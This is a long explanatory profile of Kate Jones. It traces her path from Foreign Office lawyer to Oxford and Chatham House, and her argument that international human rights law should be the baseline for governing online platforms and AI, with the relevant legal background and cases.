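# Kate Jones: from Foreign Office lawyer to UK digital regulation

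## Who is Kate Jones, and what did she do before she worked on technology?

Kate Jones is a British international lawyer and former diplomat who has run the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) since May 2023. The UK's competition, data protection, communications and financial regulators coordinate their digital work through this voluntary body. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, still named her as its chief executive in November 2026. Before her appointment, she wrote on technology for Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, and argued that international human rights law should be the baseline for governing online platforms and artificial intelligence. This law consists of the treaties, customary rules and case law that oblige states to secure listed rights to individuals.

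Jones began working on technology late in her career. She had already worked at a commercial law firm, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO, the UK's foreign ministry, since 2020 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office) and Oxford University.

| Period | Position or publication |
|---|---|
| Before about 2015 | Law degrees at Oxford; solicitor at Norton Rose; lawyer and diplomat at the FCO in London, Geneva and Strasbourg |
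| About 2015 to 2019 | Director of Oxford University's Diplomatic Studies Programme |
| 2019 | Chatham House paper on online disinformation and human rights |
| Until 2023 | Consultant and researcher on technology governance; associate fellow at Chatham House |
| 2023 | Chatham House paper on AI governance and human rights |
| Since 2 May 2023 | Chief executive of the DRCF |

The first row is vague because public accounts of those years are mostly short biographies, which name her posts without dating them. The Carnegie Council's *Kate Jones*, a profile that accompanies an article of February 2023, says she has more than 20 years of legal experience, so she was probably practising by the early 2000s. The DRCF's *Kate Jones appointed new head of Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (2023) places her work at the FCO before Oxford, so her time at Norton Rose, in London and in two foreign postings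 must all have come before about 2015.

### The Foreign Office lawyer

According to the International Institute of Communications' *Kate Jones*, the fullest of the biographies, she took her undergraduate and postgraduate degrees in law at Oxford and qualified as a solicitor at Norton Rose, a large commercial firm in the City of London. She then spent "many years" at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO). She was Legal Adviser at the UK's mission to the United Nations in Geneva and the UK's Deputy Permanent Representative to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg. World Politics Review adds that she served in London. The IAPP's *Kate Jones*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals, lists her as a trustee of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law.

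A foreign ministry keeps its own lawyers because much of what it does has legal consequences abroad. When a minister wants to sign a treaty, impose sanctions, expel a diplomat or vote for a UN resolution, the lawyers work out whether international law permits it and what it would commit the UK to. The subjects vary widely. *Rashmin Sagoo*, the London Conference's profile of another former Foreign Office lawyer, mentions EU law and the Brexit negotiations, Security Council resolutions, counterterrorism and the law of armed conflict. Most of these questions never reach a judge, so the adviser's opinion is often the last legal check before the government acts.

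Foreign Office lawyers in London mostly give advice. At a mission abroad, they may also represent the UK and negotiate wording with other governments, which is why Jones's biographies call her both a lawyer and a diplomat.

### Geneva and the UN treaties

Robson (2021), who later held a similar post, describes the bargaining in *Privilege and Power at the Palais des Nations*. As legal counsellor at the UK mission in Geneva, she worked on dozens of resolutions over 13 sessions of the UN Human Rights Council, with many late nights spent on drafting changes. Her account is evidence of what the job involved by 2021, but for Jones the only evidence is her job title. A legal adviser in Geneva can also have plenty of work outside human rights, since the city houses the World Health Organization, the UN refugee agency and the main disarmament talks.

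Geneva's human rights bodies work with law that starts from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration has thirty articles and is not a treaty, but in 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties that made most of its contents binding. One, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), covers rights including life, liberty, fair trial, privacy, thought, expression, assembly and voting. The other covers economic, social and cultural rights, including work, health and education. The UK ratified both in 1976.

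Article 2 of the ICCPR requires a state to both "respect" and "ensure" the rights in the treaty. Respecting a right means keeping the state's own officials from violating it, while ensuring it can require more, such as laws that stop private parties from destroying it. Jones's later work relies heavily on the duty to ensure rights, because online platforms are run by private companies that have not signed any human rights treaty.

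Two bodies in Geneva have similar names. The Human Rights Committee consists of 18 independent experts who review states' reports on how they apply the ICCPR. They can also hear complaints from individuals, but only against states that have accepted an optional protocol, which the UK has not. The Human Rights Council consists of 47 governments, which the General Assembly elects. It is a political body that passes resolutions, appoints investigators and reviews the record of every UN member in turn. It replaced the Commission on Human Rights in 2006. Without dates for Jones's posting, her biographies don't show whether she dealt with the Commission or the Council.

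The Council's resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does, but they matter because governments and campaigners cite the agreed wording in arguments for years. In 2012, for instance, the Council affirmed that the rights people have offline must also be protected online. This did not require a new treaty for the internet, and much of the later argument about technology and human rights starts from that principle.

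### Strasbourg and its court

Unlike the UN system, the European system has a court whose judgments bind governments. The court belongs to the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union and now has 46 member states. The UK was a founding member of the Council in 1949 and an early signatory of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) in 1950 (Donald and Leach, 2020, *Engaging with Europe after Brexit*).

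A person who believes that a state has violated the ECHR can apply to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. Few applicants win. According to the court's country profile of the UK, it dealt with 397 applications about the UK in 2025, and rejected 385 of them as inadmissible or struck them out. It delivered ten judgments, four of which found at least one violation. When the court finds a violation, the state must put it right, under the supervision of a committee of the member governments. The UK government also reports to a parliamentary committee on how it has responded, as in the Ministry of Justice's *Responding to human rights judgments* (2025). Since 2000, the Human Rights Act 1998 has allowed people to rely on most Convention rights directly in British courts.

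It is uncertain how much of this Jones handled as Deputy Permanent Representative, because the post has changed with its holder. The government's role description, *Deputy UK Permanent Representative to the Council of Europe*, describes a senior diplomat who advises the head of the mission and manages it from day to day. According to the official biography *Eleanor Hourigan*, Hourigan was a barrister who took up the post in 2016 and also served as Legal Adviser. She represented the UK in negotiations on justice and human rights, attended the meetings on carrying out the court's judgments, and was the government's contact for cases against the UK. Another deputy, Sarah Cullum, came from European policy and climate security. Jones trained as a lawyer, so her version of the job was probably closer to Hourigan's, but her biographies give only the title.

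### When a state may limit a right

Most rights in these treaties have limits, and much of human rights law consists of deciding whether a particular limit is lawful. Under the ICCPR, a state may restrict expression only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The ECHR has a similar list and requires restrictions to be "necessary in a democratic society".

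The Strasbourg court has turned those words into a sequence of questions. Did the state interfere with the right? Did it act under a law clear enough for people to foresee the consequences? Did it pursue one of the permitted aims? Was the interference necessary, meaning that it met a pressing social need and went no further than the aim justified? The court decides a large share of the cases on this last question, which lawyers call necessity and proportionality.

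*S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) shows how it works. Police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland could indefinitely keep the fingerprints and DNA of people who had been suspected of an offence but not convicted. One of the two applicants was eleven when he was arrested. The court agreed that detecting crime was a legitimate aim and that DNA records served it, but held unanimously that the policy violated the right to private life because it was disproportionate. It applied to minor and serious offences alike, and to children as well as adults, with no time limit and little chance of getting a record removed. A government can therefore have an excellent reason for a measure and still lose because the measure is too broad. The same problem arises whenever someone proposes to scan messages or take down content on a large scale.

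The same case shows a weakness of the proportionality test. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had upheld the policy in 2004, and its judges had been unanimous too that it was justified. The test requires a government to give reasons and a court to examine them, but courts can still reach different answers. The Strasbourg court even allows national authorities some latitude in striking the balance, known as the margin of appreciation. The Human Rights Committee in Geneva has declined to use that doctrine for freedom of expression. Proposals to use human rights law as a standard for technology face the same disagreement.

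A few rights allow no balancing, the best known being the ban on torture. The ICCPR also protects the freedom to think and to hold opinions without interference, and permits limits only on how people express their opinions or manifest their beliefs. Jones later used "freedom of thought" as shorthand for these inner freedoms. A state cannot justify violating them as necessary or proportionate.

### What companies owe

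All of this binds states. The main text for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. An earlier set of draft norms would have given corporations duties much like those of states, but business and many governments strongly opposed it. In 2004 the old Commission on Human Rights declared that the draft had no legal standing. The UN then appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, who spent six years developing principles that both governments and companies could accept.

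Ruggie's solution was to give states and companies different obligations. States already have a duty under their treaties to protect people from abuses by business. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to people's rights and dealing with any harm in which they are involved. This responsibility is not legally binding, but the Principles apply it to companies of any size, wherever they operate, even if the local government fails in its own duty. Both states and companies must also help to give victims access to a remedy.

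Under the Principles, a company should carry out "due diligence", which means finding out how its activities could affect people's rights, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. This should cover at least the rights in the Universal Declaration, the two 1966 treaties and the core labour standards, so a company cannot pick only the rights that suit it. The Principles are not legally binding, but some legislatures have made parts of them compulsory, as France did for its largest companies in 2017. In most of the world no court enforces them, though investors, campaigners and regulators can use them as a standard for judging a company.

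### Teaching diplomats at Oxford

From about 2015 Jones directed Oxford's Diplomatic Studies Programme, a one-year postgraduate course for working diplomats. The year she started is less well documented than the year she left. Oxford University's anniversary article, *Friendships and memories to last a lifetime*, describes her as leading the programme in June 2019. OpenGlobalRights' *Kate Jones* still calls her director and mentions her disinformation paper, which came out that November. Interim directors ran the course in 2020, and Oxford University's *Dr Yolanda Spies* gives 1 June 2021 as the start date of the next permanent director.

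The programme had a long history with her old employer, the FCO. Oxford and Cambridge had trained colonial officials since the 1920s. As the colonies became independent, their governments needed diplomats, and Oxford adapted its courses to train them. In 1969 it set up the Foreign Service Programme with the FCO, which kept that name until 2017. Burns (1997), a journalist, described the programme as a quiet attempt by the British government to keep some influence in the world after the end of empire. There is some truth in this. The FCO's Chevening scholarships paid for some students, and Jones's predecessors since 1990 had mostly been retired British ambassadors and high commissioners. But other governments nominated and often paid for their own diplomats, presumably for their own reasons.

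A course notice from Oxford University (2017) describes the programme under Jones's directorship. Most students were early or mid-career. They took four courses, in international politics, public international law, international trade and finance, and diplomatic practice, with an examination in each. A nine-month version led to a diploma, and a twelve-month version added a substantial research project and led to a master's degree. The year normally included study visits to London, Belfast, Brussels and Geneva. The programme took 20 to 30 people a year. In the anniversary article, Jones lists China, South Korea, Ghana, Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon among their home countries. Some came from states on bad terms with each other, and she thought the friendships they made at Oxford would be useful if they later had to negotiate with each other.

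It was mainly a teaching post. Her successor, Yolanda Kemp Spies, said in a 2022 Oxford University interview, *New leader, Diplomatic Studies Programme*, that research had traditionally received less emphasis there because the course was vocational. Jones was also a member of Oxford's Faculty of Law and an associate of the Oxford Human Rights Hub, according to World Politics Review. She also worked as course director for the Centre for Political and Diplomatic Studies, a separate training organisation, and sat on its advisory board. The International Institute of Communications lists both roles without dates.

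In 2019 Jones told the university that the core subjects of the course had hardly changed in fifty years. Diplomatic practice had changed the most, she said, and a good deal of the course now covered digital diplomacy and "the challenges of technology". She also said that social media was changing how democracy operates and that government had "got to get to grips with that". Her Chatham House paper on disinformation appeared a few months later.

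## How did she come to apply human rights law to technology?

Jones took up the subject while she was running the Oxford programme. She and Harriet Moynihan of Chatham House led a seminar on cyber interference in elections. The Oxford Law Faculty's notice for the seminar, *The International Human Rights Law Implications of Cyber Interference*, lists the subjects of her publications as counter-terrorism, human rights and sanctions law. None of her biographies explains why she changed fields.

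In *Online Disinformation and Political Discourse*, Jones (2019) explained that she thought the matter urgent because democracies faced challenges on the scale of those in the late 1940s, when governments drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Chatham House published the paper on 6 November 2019, the day the UK Parliament dissolved for a general election.

### A standard for the platforms

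Much of the debate at the time was about institutions. Facebook was setting up an Oversight Board to review its decisions on content, and the UK government wanted a regulator for online harms. Jones objected that people were designing these bodies without settling which standards they should apply. A board needs such standards to decide whether a post stays up, however good its procedures are.

She proposed human rights law as the source of that rule. Its drafters wanted to protect individuals from the power of authority, and by 2019 companies held some of that power. Facebook had 2.38 billion monthly users, more than the population of any country. Human rights treaties do not bind companies, so Jones relied on their responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles. She argued that no other international legal framework was available to guide them.

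The comparison with states is the weakest step in the argument. A platform cannot tax or imprison anyone, and its number of users measures its reach, not its power over each of them. Jones had better evidence in how platforms rank content. They decide which posts and adverts each user sees, disclose little about how they do it, and earn more the longer people stay. An unelected company can therefore affect a country's political debate.

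She also thought that people misunderstood the problem. She defined disinformation as false or manipulated information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm. But a message spreads because it arouses emotion, has a striking image, tells a strong story and keeps reappearing, whether or not it is true. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that targeted American voters around the 2016 election, often posted material that was neither false nor especially offensive. Fact-checkers can do little about such posts, so Jones wanted governments to look at the techniques that make messages spread. *Disinformation v Emotional Manipulation* (2026), a speech by the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, similarly treats emotional manipulation as the benchmark for online threats and disinformation as a concept of little use.

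### Four rights and a targeted voter

Freedom of expression protects false statements as well as true ones, so Jones concluded that a law simply banning fake news would violate that right. A narrower law would still have to pass the tests of necessity and proportionality. But she saw no reason for the right to protect bots and trolls, which only amplify what others express.

The right to take part in public affairs covers debate as well as voting. Jones gave the example of Caroline Spelman, a Conservative MP who announced in September 2019 that she would stand down because of abuse and death threats. Messages that discourage people from voting, such as those the Internet Research Agency allegedly aimed at American minorities in 2016, may also breach the right. Such cases are hard to win. John-Hopkins (2026), in *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms*, discusses *Bradshaw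 and Others v United Kingdom* (2025), in which the applicants accused the UK of failing to investigate Russian interference in its elections or protect against it. The Strasbourg court found no violation and emphasised how hard it is to measure the effects of disinformation.

The other two rights in the paper are privacy and freedom of thought, and both apply to the micro-targeting of voters. Political parties routinely bought data about voters, built profiles of them, predicted which message would sway each one, and sent different messages to neighbours. The UK's data protection regulator had found in 2018 that all the major parties were profiling voters and failing to explain what data they gathered or why.

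Jones argued that the right to privacy must include a right to withhold personal information and to opt out of trading and profiling based on it. In practice, voters had clicked "consent to cookies" because the website would not work properly otherwise, or a company had decided that its own commercial purposes were a "legitimate interest", which EU data protection law accepts as a ground for using data. Jones concluded that targeting voters in this way without their knowledge was inconsistent with the right to privacy. She also suggested in her recommendations that parties should arguably not be allowed to use personal data for micro-targeted persuasion at all.

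Freedom of thought is harder to apply because everyone in politics tries to change people's minds. Jones accepted that being open to many influences is part of being autonomous, but argued that people have, at a minimum, a right not to have their opinions "unknowingly manipulated or involuntarily influenced". British law already contained one such protection, a 1990 ban on subliminal advertising, which works on viewers who do not know it is there. A micro-targeted advert is only partly similar, because the voter can see it but doesn't know why she received it or what the party told everyone else. Jones did not say how much concealment turns persuasion into manipulation, and called for international discussion to produce guidance.

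Jones acknowledged that there was little law on freedom of thought. The UN Human Rights Committee had found a violation of it in only one individual complaint, *Kang v Republic of Korea* (2003), about a scheme that offered political prisoners incentives to change their beliefs. Even in that case, she suspected that the committee was thinking about the expression of beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article on freedom of thought dealt almost entirely with conscience and religion.

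The lack of cases matters more because freedom of thought is an absolute right. A court that considers privacy can allow some targeting and reject the rest as disproportionate. But any interference with freedom of thought is unlawful, so courts have a strong incentive to define the right narrowly and keep ordinary campaigning lawful. Jones's summary was accordingly more cautious about freedom of thought, saying that platforms that exploit people's biases "may be breaching" it, while it stated her finding on privacy without a "may". In her final chapter, she was bolder and found failures under all four headings.

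### Who should set the limits on speech?

Jones wanted states to decide what people may not say online. In *Putting human rights law at the core of debates*, a short version of the argument published by OpenGlobalRights, she wrote that platforms necessarily follow their commercial interests and are badly placed to judge the public interest. She counted bans on political advertising among the decisions that companies had been making themselves. Twitter had announced such a ban a week before her paper came out.

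Under her proposal, the law would stop the larger platforms from removing legitimate political speech, such as criticism of the government, and require them to remove incitement to violence. Independent regulators or "social media councils" would check their decisions. Governments should also avoid giving platforms a reason to remove posts in doubtful cases, since a platform that fears a fine for leaving a post up will take down too much.

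Jones argued that small platforms could keep their own rules, as private clubs do, and present themselves as child-friendly or Christian. But she thought the rules of Facebook, Google and Twitter should restrict no more speech than human rights law does. This would have been a large change, since Facebook's standards had a category for "objectionable content" and did not cite human rights as their basis.

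But later in the same paper, she wrote that freedom of expression does not stop a private platform from refusing to host lawful speech. The two passages are consistent if the first describes a non-binding responsibility and the second the law. On that reading, a large platform could ignore her limit without breaking any law, unless a state chose to enforce it.

### Arguing from the drafting history

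Jones wrote an appendix on the history of propaganda law to answer both people who believed that freedom of expression ruled out any control of disinformation and others who believed that the internet needed new international rules. Lawyers interpreting a treaty start with its words and may then use the negotiating record to confirm their meaning. Jones did this for Article 20 of the ICCPR, which requires states to prohibit propaganda for war and advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

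Her account goes back to a 1936 League of Nations convention on the use of broadcasting in the cause of peace. Governments that joined had to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were incorrect. The convention covered private as well as state broadcasters, so a treaty had already required governments to control false information from private sources. Only 22 states joined, the United States stayed out, and the convention did little to restrain propaganda in the Second World War. The UK, France, Australia and the Netherlands withdrew after the Soviet Union joined in 1983.

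After the war, governments argued for about twenty years over whether to restrict propaganda. The Soviet Union wanted broad bans, while the United States wanted voluntary measures. Jones found that the division was not simply East against West. René Cassin, the French delegate, proposed limiting expression that failed to present news truthfully and impartially, and British officials led the drafting of a convention that would have allowed restrictions on the systematic spread of false reports. Sixteen non-Western states eventually proposed the compromise on incitement to hatred that became the second part of Article 20. It passed without Western support, and several Western states, including the UK, later entered reservations.

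Jones concluded that the drafters had considered disinformation and had not meant to put it beyond all restriction, so the existing articles should be adequate. Her reading of the drafters' intent is convincing, but her conclusion that the articles are adequate is less so, because the drafting record also shows that proposals aimed at falsehood as such failed. The text that survived covers war and hatred, but not a false rumour about a candidate's health. To restrict that rumour, a government would have to rely on the general exceptions to freedom of expression, such as public order or the rights of others.

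### Does law made for states fit companies?

Critics of using human rights law for content moderation often say that it is the wrong kind of law because its tests assume a government that passes legislation, pursues public aims and answers to courts, whereas a company has no legislature and no mandate to decide what public order or public morals require. A company also has to work faster than any court could. In 2019 Facebook was receiving about two million reports of inappropriate content a day and had 15,000 reviewers, or more than 130 reports per reviewer. The law also varies from place to place. European courts, for example, have upheld bans on Holocaust denial that would be unconstitutional in the United States.

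Jones conceded much of this. She wrote that platforms are not well placed to apply the ICCPR's exceptions, and that national differences make the task harder. She proposed that states set the limits, platforms apply them in individual cases, and independent bodies hear appeals and check for consistency. Precise standards could differ between countries within the international rules. She also expected less of the law than the critics assumed, because she wanted it as a framework for weighing interests and did not expect it to settle every case.

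This deals fairly well with the complaint about legitimacy, at least in democracies. It helps less where the government wants to silence its opponents, because the limits the government sets are likely to be the problem. Jones recognised the danger, and her safeguards were independent oversight and the requirement that national rules comply with human rights law, which such a government would probably ignore. She did not solve the problem of scale either. She accepted that there might be "no pragmatic alternative" to decisions by platforms, and recommended more transparency and better procedures.

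According to the Oxford Law Faculty's *Kate Jones examines how human rights frameworks should guide regulation*, 160 people came to the paper's launch, and articles in *The Times* and *Forbes* referred to the research. Others were doing similar work. Mchangama, Alkiviadou and Mendiratta (2021) set out a human rights approach to content moderation in *A framework of first reference*, written for the Danish think tank Justitia. Colomina, Sànchez Margalef and Youngs (2021) urged the EU to emphasise human rights more in its response to disinformation in *The Impact of Disinformation on Democratic Processes and Human Rights*, a study for the European Parliament.

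### Technical standards for AI

By the end of 2021 Jones was working as a consultant and researcher on law and technology. She was a senior associate of Oxford Information Labs, a company headed by Emily Taylor, a lawyer with more than twenty years in internet policy. Jones and Taylor wrote *Harmonising Artificial Intelligence* (McFadden, Jones and colleagues, 2021) with Mark McFadden, an internet infrastructure specialist, and Georgia Osborn, an analyst at the company. The paper examined a neglected part of the EU's draft AI Act.

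The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act proposed requiring providers of "high-risk" AI, such as software that selects job applicants, to manage risks, use good data, keep records and arrange human oversight. The most serious breaches of the Act could bring fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. The duties were broad, and a company could not easily tell when it had done enough.

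The draft relied on harmonised standards to fill in the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a technical standard for a particular duty, checks the result against its request, and lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning the authorities assume that its product meets the legal duties the standard covers. Companies don't have to follow the standard, but those that don't must show compliance in some other way, and in some cases they lose the option of assessing themselves. Under the draft, a national authority could still order a compliant system to be changed or withdrawn if it put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

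McFadden and colleagues saw that this gave standards bodies considerable influence over rights. A risk management standard might specify which tests a maker of recruitment software should run. If the standard's drafters knew little about discrimination, the company could run every test and still miss discrimination in its software. Engineers with commercial interests dominated the work, and experts on fundamental rights were almost entirely absent. When the Commission consulted on its standards strategy, no human rights organisation replied. Standards were also slow to develop, taking about three years each. The paper recommended training, earlier notice of planned work and a way for rights experts to participate meaningfully.

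It also complicated the case for human rights law as a common standard. The authors warned that the boundaries of rights differ between jurisdictions, and that some of Europe's protections could be lost if a European body simply adopted an international standard.

Later writers were more doubtful about standards. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, wrote that standards bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Gornet (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argued that no technical standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge must decide them. If Gornet is right, adding more rights experts to the committees would improve the standards but would not make them a reliable test of whether a system violates rights.

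### Foreign interference and the Online Safety Bill

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Jones returned to disinformation in an interview with EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation (*Protecting Freedom of Speech Against Information Manipulation*, 2022). She repeated that freedom of expression protects false speech but "doesn't protect techniques of manipulation", and compared this to contract law, where a misrepresentation can undo an agreement.

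Her legal argument had shifted since 2019. She still mentioned freedom of thought, but relied mainly on the established exceptions for national security and public order. Her argument now depended on the intention to disrupt, whether or not the material was true. This gave her a firmer legal basis and a recent judgment to cite, in which the EU's court had upheld sanctions against the Russian state broadcaster RT.

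The RT case is an awkward example for Jones, who mainly objected to manipulative techniques, because the sanctions stopped all of the broadcaster's output, including accurate reports. She defended the sanctions as lawful, necessary and proportionate. She also admitted that governments had not agreed on a boundary between legitimate information campaigns and manipulation, and that this left room for charges of hypocrisy.

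She was more specific about the British government's proposed offence of foreign interference. It would cover intentionally manipulating how people take part in politics or carry out public functions. The manipulator would also have to commit another offence or use coercion or misrepresentation, and either have links to a foreign power or intend to benefit one. The offence would not cover an ordinary voter who shared a false story. The government planned to make it a priority offence in the Online Safety Bill, so that platforms would have to use proportionate systems to reduce users' exposure to such interference. Jones welcomed the draft as careful and presented the Bill as part of a gradual tightening of platforms' duties.

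Jones was on the programme of a Center for Data Innovation discussion on 29 June 2022 about the Bill's effects on encryption and anonymity. A service that cannot read its users' encrypted messages cannot search them for unlawful material, and weakening the encryption would expose everyone's messages. In 2019 Jones had written that possible restrictions on speech in private spaces such as WhatsApp needed urgent consideration under human rights law, but she had not proposed any restrictions.

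## What did she argue about AI governance?

In early 2023 Jones extended her argument about platforms to artificial intelligence in general. Companies, governments and campaigners had by then written more than 165 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. In *AI governance and human rights* (Jones, 2023), a Chatham House research paper published that January, she argued that they were repeating work that human rights lawyers had already done. She made the case more briefly in February in *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* (2023), published by the Carnegie Council.

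The Swiss foreign ministry funded the Chatham House project, and Jones discussed its subject at a roundtable in Geneva in May 2022. She thanked Lukas Madl and the advisory board of Innovethic, an AI ethics company, for conversations, but did not say whether she sat on the board.

### How far had people overlooked human rights?

Her main evidence came from *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard reviewed 36 prominent sets of AI principles. They found that 23 mentioned international human rights and five used them as a framework. Jones wrote that around 15% of the documents that mentioned human rights used them as a framework, but five is 22% of those 23 documents and 14% of all 36. Nearly two-thirds of the documents did mention human rights, so the figures support only the narrower complaint that documents mentioned human rights but made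 little use of them. Global Partners Digital and a Stanford policy centre similarly found that most national AI strategies published by the start of 2020 referred to human rights, usually in passing.

Jones also thought that the people who build AI and the people who know human rights law rarely met. A leading conference on fairness in computing accepted more than 180 papers in 2022, and only three mentioned human rights in their abstracts. At RightsCon, a large conference on technology and human rights, 11% of that year's attendees came from companies and 4% from governments.

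The count of abstracts probably overstates the neglect. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring deals with the right to non-discrimination even if its abstract doesn't use the phrase. But Jones complained in part that computer scientists were working on such problems without drawing on existing court decisions about them.

She blamed this partly on who took part in the discussions. Governments often brought in human rights lawyers late, if at all, and companies seldom asked for human rights expertise when advertising AI ethics jobs. She also listed nine "myths" that she thought put people off.

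### The case for a baseline

Jones argued that governments had already agreed, in human rights law, on the norms that AI governance needed. Every state has joined at least some of the UN human rights treaties, and she thought a new global agreement on AI was unlikely while relations between governments were so poor. Human rights law also has tests of necessity and proportionality for weighing competing interests, and procedures for finding and reducing harm. It entitles people to a remedy when something goes wrong, which many sets of AI principles did not provide.

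Jones did not think human rights law was enough by itself, because it develops slowly and may not cover every harm that AI causes. For example, writers on AI ethics often want systems to be explainable and a person to be involved in important decisions. Lawyers do not usually count either requirement as a human right, although Jones thought both might follow from existing duties to give reasons for a decision and allow people to contest it. She therefore called human rights the baseline, to which governments could add new rights and companies could add their own ethical principles.

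### Why not rely on ethics?

Jones disagreed with the many people working on AI who thought that ethics already did this job. She argued that ethics is a branch of philosophy with many competing versions, so a company can choose the one that suits it, and no court will give a remedy to someone it has treated unethically. She compared the enthusiasm for AI ethics with that for human rights in the 1940s, when the idea was popular but people had not agreed on what it meant. Governments spent years negotiating human rights treaties, and she saw no evidence that agreeing on AI ethics from scratch would be easier.

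Her favourite example was fairness. In her Carnegie Council article, she complained that AI ethicists debated when to treat people alike and when to treat them differently as if the problem were new, although discrimination law has dealt with it for decades. The law prohibits treating people worse because of their race or sex. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a uniform rule disadvantages one group without an objective justification. Her Chatham House paper described an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for specialised care. The algorithm judged how ill patients were by the expected cost of treating them. Because hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, it referred them less often than white patients. A lawyer would recognise this as likely indirect discrimination.

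The law is less useful when the unfairness has nothing to do with a protected characteristic such as race. Jones imagined a travel insurer that arbitrarily doubles the premium for customers who have opted out of marketing messages. She suggested only that the rules on fair legal proceedings might be a basis for guidelines on such decisions.

Canca (2019), a philosopher who runs the AI Ethics Lab, had already objected in *AI & Global Governance* to replacing ethics with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Canca gave the example of AI that diagnoses disease. It can serve patients' right to life, but its developers need medical data, and using that data may harm the right to privacy. If they cannot find a technical way to avoid the conflict, the Declaration offers no guidance on resolving it. A utilitarian would at least have the principle of reducing overall harm.

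Jones cited Canca's article and answered that the tests of necessity and proportionality exist to resolve such conflicts. Courts have also adapted these tests to new technology, as the European Court of Human Rights did when it considered bulk interception of online communications.

This is a good answer to an article about the Declaration alone, but Canca had anticipated part of it. She wrote that anyone who goes beyond the Declaration to binding national laws will find interpretations that are no longer universal. This is a problem for Jones, who recommended human rights law as both clear and internationally accepted. Almost every government accepts a right to privacy, but a hospital deciding whether it may share patient records needs much more detailed rules, and those vary from country to country. Jones considered the room for national variation an advantage, but it gives a company that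 sells the same software in many countries less certainty than she promised.

Proportionality also leaves a judge to decide how much privacy is worth giving up for better diagnosis, which is partly an ethical question. But Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, argued that human rights law can supply authoritative definitions of disputed terms such as fairness and equality. She also considered the criticism that this law is ineffective.

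### Companies and innovation

Human rights law largely binds only governments. Jones answered this objection by arguing that companies still have a responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles, and that investors, campaigners and some national laws were pushing them to take it seriously.

Her account of what it would change is more persuasive. Many companies already reviewed their AI products for ethical risks, but often considered only a few issues, such as bias and privacy. Reviews tended to stop once the product was in use, and companies rarely published the risks they had found. Some also weighed risks against benefits. For example, Google's principles at the time allowed it to go ahead with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company should reduce the risk to people's rights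 even if the product has large benefits.

Jones accepted that a purely voluntary approach was unlikely to protect people adequately and called for regulation, so her answer to the objection depends on governments.

She gave less evidence on innovation. She argued that human rights set minimum standards and rule out only egregious conduct, and that most innovators want common rules so that less scrupulous competitors cannot undercut them. This is plausible for a large company with a legal department, but she also wrote that assessing the effects of AI can be slow and expensive, especially for small companies. If so, common rules will burden small companies much more than large ones.

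Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar who also supports a human rights approach, examined other objections to it: that human rights may be too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract to be a basis for governing AI. She rebutted all four and urged people to move from calling for the approach to putting it into practice. Jones considered the objection about individualism when she discussed privacy. She rejected proposals to replace the individual right to privacy with a collective interest in how organisations handle data, because she thought the existing right was flexible enough to protect groups. But she accepted that complaints systems deal better with serious harm to a few people than with smaller harm to many, and that AI can affect very large numbers of people. She therefore wanted groups to be able to challenge a whole system.

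### Facial recognition in Cardiff

Jones divided AI governance into the principles a system should meet, the processes for checking that it meets them, and the remedies if it does not. In her chapter on remedies, she discussed a British case on police facial recognition that involved all three.

South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras filmed people as they passed, and software converted each face into a set of measurements and compared it with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If a face was similar enough to one on the watchlist, the software alerted an officer, who decided whether to act. It immediately deleted faces that did not match. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, the overwhelming majority belonging to people of no interest to them.

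Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he challenged the police in the High Court and lost. The Court of Appeal unanimously upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

The judges held that the police had interfered with Bridges's right to private life without an adequate basis in law, because the existing rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. One police document allowed officers to include people "where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police.

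But Bridges lost on proportionality. The Court of Appeal held that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The judges did not need to decide this, because an interference without a proper legal basis is unlawful anyway. They also considered only the two occasions when he had been near the cameras. His barrister wanted them to count the effect on everyone who had been there, but they refused because Bridges had not challenged a general policy. They accepted that counting everyone might be appropriate in a case that did.

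This gives some support to the criticism that human rights law is too individualistic. If judges look at one claimant at a time, a small intrusion may seem justified every time, however many people it affects. A challenge to a whole system can turn out differently. Jones described a February 2020 case in which a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a program that predicted which social security claimants were likely to commit fraud. The court found that the law behind SyRI did not adequately balance its benefits to society against the intrusion into people's private lives.

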